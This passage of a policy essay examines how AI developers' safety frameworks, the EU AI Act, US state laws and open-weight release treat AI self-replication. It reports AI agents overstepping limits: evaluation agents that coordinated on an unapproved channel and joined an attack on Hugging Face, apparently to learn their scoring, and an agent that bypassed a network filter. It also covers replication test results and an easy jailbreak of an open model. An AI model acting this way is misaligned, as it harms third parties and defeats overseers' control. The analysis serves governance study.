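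On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, and said that more than two years' experience had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, mentions autonomous replication only in its changelog. Anthropic probably removed it from the policy in the February rewrite, since the company lists no such change for the versions in between. Anthropic had already removed the automatic trigger sixteen months before that rewrite.

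Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every serious competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic needs to catch up. It would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

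The remaining threshold closest to one on replication covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. A model that only copied itself to a rented server would not clearly cross it.

### The same retreat at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four risk categories, including model autonomy. A model's autonomy would be critical if, among other things, it could profitably survive and replicate in the wild despite attempts to shut it down, or if it could copy out its own weights under the security then in place. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained critical after safeguards, which did not require it to stop any work at the time. When OpenAI tested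 GPT-4o in 2024, the model completed some of the steps involved in replication but scored 0% on the full tasks over 100 trials.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has no category for model autonomy. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as one of three "Tracked Categories", along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to its "Research Categories". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and better tests for these areas.

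According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication seems most likely to have failed on measurability, since The Decoder describes the research categories as poorly understood or lacking adequate tests. It can hardly have failed on severity. If measurability was the problem, OpenAI had a reason to build better tests, but less pressure to finish them because no threshold depended on the results.

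OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* treats loss of control as a systemic risk and defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition doesn't mention copying, though it would clearly cover a model running on strangers' computers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 17 May 2024 had the most concrete wording of the three. Its autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 2, of 4 February 2025, dropped this level, kept thresholds for AI research, and added a section on deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind's announcement highlighted the new section and changes to security and deployment, but not the removal of the replication level. Version 3, of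 22 September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation but did not restore the one for replication.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) listed five companies whose policies, by April 2025, dealt with risks from AI improving AI: these three, Microsoft and Amazon. The industry had largely settled on monitoring AI's ability to do AI research. Anthropic had openly hoped that others would adopt frameworks like its own, but shared practice also makes it harder to bring back replication thresholds once companies have dropped them. A developer that restored one alone might have to pause while its competitors carried on.

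### Who could approve the changes

Nobody outside the companies could have blocked these changes. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, changes needed approval from the board of directors, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the same approval rule applies. The Trust has no veto over changes.

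Anthropic has never promised much notice of changes to its safety framework, and its commitment has weakened. In 2023 it promised to record any update in the document before implementing it, and from October 2024 it promised to publish a new version before the changes took effect. A day's notice would have satisfied either wording. By July 2026 it was promising to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, which requires no advance notice. Even the simplified procedure for changing the annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments more than a day's notice.

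OpenAI's process is internal too. Under the 2023 framework, its Preparedness team reported to a Safety Advisory Group and recommended any changes it thought necessary. The group advised the company's leadership, which made decisions that the board could overrule. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have promised the public a fixed notice period.

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Not every change gave the company more freedom. In April 2026, for example, it let the Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But a rule is unlikely to become locked in when only one body can block changes to it and that body is inside the company the rule binds. The danger is that the company will weaken the rule whenever following it becomes expensive.

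### What the tests found

Models were getting better at replication while the thresholds were disappearing from companies' safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests measure component skills, such as obtaining computing power or copying weights, in simplified settings. AISI cautions that a model that does well on these tests may still fail under real conditions.

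AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) can be roughly compared with the trigger that Anthropic had discarded, which was set at passing half the tasks, with ten attempts allowed. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 when only the hardest version of each was counted. The model was therefore well above the old threshold on the easier measure and just below it on the harder one.

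Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have done worse on Anthropic's tasks than on AISI's, but the old trigger would probably still have begun to matter within months of its removal. AISI also concluded that none of the models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, so if the old trigger had fired, it might well have been a false alarm.

The evaluator METR, which was called ARC Evals when it advised Anthropic on the original tests, reached similar conclusions about later models. In August 2025 it judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through "rogue replication", in which AI systems spread and sustain themselves outside human control. It reached the same judgment about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) had found no decisive barrier to rogue agents spreading on a large scale once they were capable enough.

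METR's 2025 judgments depended partly on those models being able to complete only short tasks, and newer models can complete much longer ones. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. By May, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR does not consider its tasks reliable beyond that length. METR's judgment of GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

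### A better measure or a weaker promise

Anthropic had good reasons to drop its 2023 test. The test was easy to pass, it triggered safeguards meant for a different problem, and AISI later found that a model could do well on similar tasks without being a credible threat. Anthropic had called the tasks placeholders from the beginning. No published result suggests that any of its models was about to reach the threshold in October 2024.

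AI research may also be the more important ability to watch. Anthropic argues that if AI systems greatly accelerate AI development, all the other dangerous abilities could follow very quickly. One could add that a model good enough to replace a researcher would probably have most of the skills needed to replicate, so a research threshold would catch it anyway.

That last argument assumes that a model will be able to do AI research before it can spread. This is risky to assume, because the small models that copied themselves in the Fudan experiments were clearly not capable of AI research. But the experiments don't prove that dangerous replication will come first, since copying files onto an available machine is much easier than earning money and avoiding shutdown.

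The replacement has also been hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower AI research threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. It redefined the research threshold in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

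Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former rate without help from AI, but AI tools double that slower rate, so progress continues as before. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because steady progress doesn't show that the dramatic acceleration it is worried about has begun. That choice is defensible, but to check it an outsider would have to know how fast progress would have been without AI. The old replication test was crude, but an outsider with access to the model could have run it.

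Companies have also loosened their commitments. Anthropic turned an automatic requirement into an aim, and a promise that applied whatever its competitors did into one that depends on what they do. In a footnote in its 2024 policy, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It gave a reason for this change, as it did for most of the others, but companies can usually find a reason to relax a rule that is about to constrain them.

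GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, the text was worth little. Even so, a company that breaks a published promise has to answer to its employees, journalists and perhaps regulators, and it has much less to answer for if it amends the promise first.

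The argument about poor measures explains why Anthropic dropped an easy laboratory test, but not why no company kept a harder one. OpenAI's critical level and Google DeepMind's autonomy level described the danger itself, a model that sustains copies of itself in the real world, and Anthropic had sketched much the same thing for ASL-4. A model that crossed one of those levels would have been alarming on any view. The companies may have found the levels too difficult to test, or thought other thresholds would be reached first, but they could still have kept them and admitted that the tests were unfinished. Anthropic seems mostly to have been correcting a bad measure in October 2024, but the absence of any replication threshold two years later looks more like a weakened commitment.

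### After the Hugging Face attack

An accident in July 2026 showed how quickly a company revises its rules after a shock. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents, which it had intended to keep isolated. OpenAI launched the agents, and they did not copy themselves. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

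The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

None of the replication thresholds would have applied to this attack, including the ones the companies had dropped. Those thresholds covered what a model could do unaided, but people had deliberately started every copy, which even the Beijing red line allows. The number of copies and their ability to work together made the attack possible on that scale. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the capabilities of "a large collection of models working together" could be hard to predict, but it set no threshold for the size of the collection.

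OpenAI responded by pausing deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models. It announced the pause on 18 August, and Axios reported it in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

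A broader pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

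No treaty body could have acted so fast, but OpenAI also decided for itself what to pause and when it was safe to start again. None of the measures it announced appears to limit the number of copies in an evaluation or require special approval above a certain number, although counting agents is much easier than measuring their ability to replicate. A cap on everything a company runs would be unworkable at a company like Anthropic. A cap on groups of agents that can communicate seems more practical, but OpenAI's 1,200 agents would have complied with it because they were supposed to be isolated from each other. To catch a case like this one, a limit would have to count every agent in the evaluation, even if no one expected the agents to find each other.

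## Self-replication in the EU AI Act and in American state law

OpenAI decided alone when to pause its training runs after the Hugging Face attack and when to restart them. The European Union's AI Act takes away some of that discretion by requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce certain risks, a duty they can't rewrite when it becomes expensive. But self-replication appears only in a recital, which is part of the Act's long introduction, and in a voluntary code that accompanies the Act. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, none of which mentions self-replication.

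### What recital 110 can do

An EU regulation opens with recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, followed by articles, which contain the binding rules. *Recital 110* of the AI Act covers the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Among the dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", it lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" and models that train other models.

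The legislators were passing on an existing concern. Their list closely follows the voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023, which used almost the same words about models copying themselves. The recital doesn't define a copy or mention human approval.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a rule but can't itself be a rule, and in 1998 that nobody can use a recital to depart from an article. Suppose a developer argued that it doesn't have to look for self-replication because self-replication isn't a systemic risk. The Commission could cite recital 110 to show that the legislators thought otherwise, but it couldn't fine the developer for violating the recital.

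Recitals rarely change, because an amending law usually has its own recitals and leaves the old ones alone. The EU's 2026 revision of the Act did not change the sentence on self-replication. That sentence will probably last as long as the Act does, but so little depends on it that nobody has much reason to oppose it.

### From the articles to the Code of Practice

The articles of the EU AI Act don't mention copying. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the provider of such a model, even an open one, to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

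The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers with duties under Article 55, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they are meeting their duties, while others must show that they have another adequate way of meeting them.

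The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, mentions self-replication in two appendices. One lists "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" among possible sources of systemic risk. The other names four risks that every signatory must consider, including loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the things from which this risk may emerge.

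A signatory therefore has to analyse loss of control, decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't, but it doesn't have to set a replication threshold. A company could consider replication, conclude that its model is more likely to escape control by deceiving people, and put most of its effort into testing for deception. Even so, signatories must do more about replication than the current safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require.

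The Code also contains a more ordinary replication norm. Signatories must keep a registry of every device and location where they store unreleased model parameters, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. The rule applies whether a person or a model does the copying. If the alerts worked, they would detect a model sending its own parameters to a rented server, but not a company starting another thousand agents on its own machines. The registry records where the parameters are stored, not how many instances are running.

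OpenAI's 1,200 agents fit better under other listed risk sources, such as parallelisation and interactions with other AI models. The drafters recognised that many copies working together could be dangerous, but they set no limit on the number of copies.

### Who can change each level

The levels of the Act have very different revision rules. The table lists the procedures in the Act as adopted in 2024 and the general rules for EU legislation and standards.

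| Level | Bearing on replication | Who can change it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital | Names self-replication as a concern | Parliament and Council, which normally leave old recitals alone | None |
| Article | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Whole Act by August 2029, then every four years; list of prohibited practices every year |
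| Annex XIII | Criteria for treating a model as a systemic risk, including its autonomy | Commission, by delegated act | No fixed date |
| Delegated act | Can move the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No fixed date; the power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews unless either objects |
| Code of Practice | Lists self-replication as a source of risk | Providers and experts, with the Commission's AI Office organising the work | "As appropriate" |
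| Technical standard | Could specify tests for replication | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | At least every five years |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power Parliament and the Council have given it. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can also take the power back. The Act gives the Commission this power over some annexes but not Annex I, which lists the EU product-safety laws that the Act builds on.

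How hard it is to change the replication norm depends on the change. The Commission could use a delegated act to add success on a replication test to the criteria in Annex XIII, which would bring more models under Article 55, but it couldn't use one to forbid self-replication. Parliament and the Council would have to do that by amending Article 5, which contains the Act's prohibitions. A revision of the Code, or perhaps just guidance from the AI Office, would be enough to clarify that an agent starting a helper on its operator's servers doesn't count as self-replication.

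The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried that even the easier procedures would be too slow. They had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already had an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the text. The Act sets no interval for reviewing codes.

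### Eight months to change the dates

The EU has amended the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That took 250 days, which is fast for EU legislation.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems the most consequential change. These rules, which cover systems such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by existing safety laws, the date moved back by a year, to 2 August 2028.

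According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply after it had confirmed that measures to help companies comply were available, with the two later dates as a limit. Parliament and the Council kept the dates and dropped the condition. A condition adapts better to events, but it is harder for companies to plan around, and this one would have left the Commission to judge when everyone was ready.

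The Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role and gives companies more room to process personal data when they check for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause in regulation.

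Delay was easier to agree on than most new substance because the legislators only had to settle on dates and could put off arguments about the content of the rules. They also had a deadline, since the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied on 2 August, before many companies could comply. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that publication came at the very last minute, nine days before that date. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreements over Annex I held them up. The choice of which safety law covers which products affects particular industries, so they have reason to fight over it.

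The two new prohibitions are an exception. Legislators could add them without much of a fight because hardly anyone will publicly defend sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. A ban on self-replication would be harder to add because it would need a definition that separates a model spreading across the internet from an agent starting a helper, and companies that use helpers every day would want a say in that definition. Legislators would also face no deadline after which something unwelcome would happen if they failed to agree.

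The EU amended the AI Act through the Omnibus about two years after adopting it, which is good evidence that the Act isn't locked in. The Omnibus is weaker evidence that the EU could quickly correct a mistaken definition, because the part of the negotiation most like such a correction caused the delay.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, uses the word "copying" only in its definition of "deploy", which covers giving a model to others to use, modify or copy.

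The law comes closest to covering self-replication where it refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer therefore has to consider replication only if it could lead to a disaster on that scale.

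If a model copied its weights to a rented server and then did nothing, its developer might not have to report it under SB 53. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the removal of weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. The developer might still have to report the copy if the model had deceived the developer to get past monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had simply used an account that somebody forgot to close, the developer would probably have nothing to report, even though the proposed international red line is meant to prevent something close to this.

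New York's original law came closer to covering self-replication. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act listed the "escape of model weights" alongside theft as a type of safety incident, according to National Law Review. Such an incident counted even if no one was hurt, as long as it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the state then replaced much of the text with California's. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the word "escape" and counts removal of the weights only if it results in death or injury. New York lost its closest equivalent to a rule on self-replication by copying California's definitions, perhaps without anyone involved thinking about replication.

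Illinois copied the same definitions in SB 315. The bill had been stuck since April 2025, but the state senate revived it on 7 May 2026 and both houses had passed it by 29 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The votes were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Using text already tested in two other states probably made this speed possible. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also adds a requirement of its own, that large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

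All three states have a procedure for suggesting changes, but California's is the narrowest. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve". That is true of which companies it covers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk, which the yearly recommendations don't have to address. The department could therefore report every year that the computing threshold is out of date without having to consider whether the law should cover self-replication.

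An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced this power with the recommendations to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that any change must now pass the Legislature.

In New York and Illinois, the yearly reports can recommend updates to any part of the law, beginning in 2028 and 2029. The office that administers New York's law can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might be able to ask developers about self-replication without new legislation, though it couldn't change the statute's definition of an incident.

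### Who would defend the existing wording

Once companies have built their procedures around a definition, they have a reason to keep it. A developer covered by the three state laws can now write one framework, train its staff on one definition of catastrophic risk and send similar reports to three governments. If California alone added unauthorised self-replication to its list of incidents, the developer would need a separate procedure for California, so it might oppose the change even if it thought the new definition was better. Lawyers and the auditors that Illinois requires would share some of this interest in keeping the laws aligned.

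Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as built on the same regulatory template. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions for the state's law, it must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and must follow a federal definition where doing so is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopts a poor definition first, this review may lead California to adopt it too.

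The EU's wording is also spreading. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, repeats the Code's description of loss of control, including the reference to self-replication. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control in similar terms but leaves out the sources of the risk. A technical standard would reinforce the use of this wording, because a company that meets a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Companies usually send engineers to the committees that write such standards, and those engineers are unlikely to vote for a revision that makes their own tests obsolete.

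So far, though, this is mostly a prediction. No one appears to have campaigned to keep the phrase "evading the control", and companies that rewrite their own frameworks every few months can presumably cope with a new definition. Compliance costs can also turn companies against a rule, as they did before the Omnibus, when many wanted more time. New York's rewrite is the best evidence that borrowed definitions matter. It shows that the wish for uniform laws can lead a state to drop unusual wording, but it does not yet show that this wish can stop all the states from changing their wording together.

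The state laws also affect what companies promise. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This discourages companies from quietly changing their rules, though Anthropic's short explanation for dropping its replication trigger might well have satisfied the requirement. The penalty also gives a company a reason not to restore a replication threshold, since it can't be fined for failing to follow a threshold it hasn't set.

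### Can the details change while the principle holds?

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that its layered structure solves much of the problem. The legislators wrote a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which should remain sensible for decades, and left the details to texts that others can revise. If researchers find a better test for self-replication, companies can adopt it without waiting for Parliament. The Code's signatories also agree to interpret it according to its purpose, because AI is developing so quickly. Under that interpretation, a helper agent that its operator can shut down at any time needn't count as a loss of control, regardless of what the copying is called.

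The arrangement has already worked for AI agents. The Act doesn't define them, but the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them, so the EU didn't have to amend the Act when agents became common.

The AI Act's binding articles don't mention self-replication. The general principle is in recital 110, which can't bind anyone, and the detail is in the Code, which companies may decline to sign. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the general prohibition is binding and the lists beneath it can change. The next drafters of the Code could remove self-replication from both appendices without contradicting any article. The Commission could object by citing the recital, but it would be arguing about the meaning of "systemic risk", not enforcing a rule on replication.

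Revising the details may also take too long. A developer can adopt a new way of running agents in a week, while California's recommendations come once a year and then have to pass the Legislature. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, the lead sponsors of the three state laws, wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a framework for slowing down, with independent verification, though not as a replacement for legislation.

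The EU could put a duty on replication in the AI Act itself without writing a fixed definition into it. Parliament and the Council could add a sentence to Article 55 requiring providers to prevent their models from setting up copies that nobody can find and shut down, and leave the tests to the Code. The Commission could then cite that article when objecting to a Code that ignored replication. Companies would still argue about what the sentence required, and because it would be in an article, Parliament and the Council would have to agree again to correct it.

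## Open-weight release: a permission to copy that cannot be withdrawn

A developer that has published a model's weights can't promise to find and shut down every copy, because it doesn't know who has one. Open-weight release is probably the broadest permission for AI replication, and no legislature decided to grant it. Companies began publishing weights, other people built on them, and governments later wrote their rules to fit the practice.

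### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the company permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. A downloaded copy will still work in ten years, even on an offline computer. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

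People can also change what they download. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 retraining the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models to follow instructions, and put a demonstration called Alpaca online. The team took it down about a week later because of its cost and weak content filters, but others already had the data and code to make their own. A retrained model has different weights, so a rule about exact copies would not cover it, even if it kept nearly all of the original's abilities.

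Safeguards are among the easiest parts of a model to change. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from 2026, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without retraining by repeating the request a few times.

Most open models come with a licence, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find. Since Llama 2, Meta has required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That condition is easy to enforce because there are only a handful of such companies and Meta knows them all. Meta's terms also prohibited military use. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, described a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT that they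 had built on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back.

### How the practice became the rule

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, somebody posted them where anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted or linked to copies, but the notices didn't affect files that people had already saved. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for research and most commercial uses.

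The unauthorised copying came first, and the general permission followed within five months. The upload looks like the kind of small accident that matters in path dependence, though Meta might well have opened its models anyway.

The American government considered the question the following year. In an executive order, President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, for advice. NTIA replied in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists the three policies the agency weighed: restricting weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about *marginal* risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with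 closed models and other technology.

NTIA kept the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future models. NTIA's advice was sensible on the evidence of 2024, and it left the policy open to revision. But every model that developers released during the monitoring would stay released, whatever the monitors found. The monitoring also depended on a government that wanted to do it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and by July his administration was encouraging open models.

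Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires very large users to ask permission, as Meta's does. A developer therefore has lighter duties if it keeps fewer rights over copies of its model.

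The systemic-risk exception may also fail to cover some strong open models, because it relies on a presumption about training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released eleven months earlier. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scores higher on Epoch's index of general ability, at 148 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 142. The presumption alone would therefore cover the weaker closed model but not the stronger open one, although the Commission could still designate such a model individually.

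DeepSeek made open release a strategy for Chinese companies. It published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, the OpenAI model that introduced this kind of reasoning. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness China's "secret sauce". Chinese companies gave up revenue and gained trust and users around the world in return.

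### Who depends on the next release

A company can still decide on its own whether to publish its next model. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, without downloadable weights. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model that autumn. It also reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before releasing them. These decisions did not affect the older Qwen models, which are among the most downloaded in the world.

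A government that tried to stop open release would meet organised resistance. In July 2026, when the Trump administration seemed to be considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia put together an open letter against them. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since it sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model. OpenAI and Google didn't sign at first but did so days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence, according to Masnick (2026), in *open weights*. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thinks the restrictions it wanted would remove most of what makes open models useful.

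Ordinary companies also depend on these models. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make US companies that use Chinese models disclose this on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on Chinese models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support. If the United States required licences for publishing weights, its courts might have to decide whether weights are protected speech. Vagle (2026) considers this question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

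The most detailed proposal to control open weights now comes from China, whose companies release most of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models with at least two trillion parameters and of models among the world's top ten. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, foreigners could still use these models through apps and websites, but deploying one on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft is therefore a fairly pure replication norm, since it restricts who may hold a copy but does not restrict use.

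Even this draft concedes a lot to existing practice. It would exempt technology that is already public and grant open-source releases automatic licences, so that exports could go ahead once registered, as the commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The controls were still a draft on 20 November, but temporary registration was already compulsory, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes.

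Announcing a restriction in advance can also prompt the releases it is meant to prevent. ChinaTalk points out that because the draft exempts models that are already public, companies have a reason to rush out models above its thresholds before the rule is final. A government that consults for a month before restricting release may get a month of extra releases that cannot be undone. Requiring registration from the first day reduces this problem, though the requirement seems designed mainly to collect information.

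### How long a government has to act

If a government first sees a dangerous ability in a closed model and wants to keep it out of open ones, the time it has to act depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

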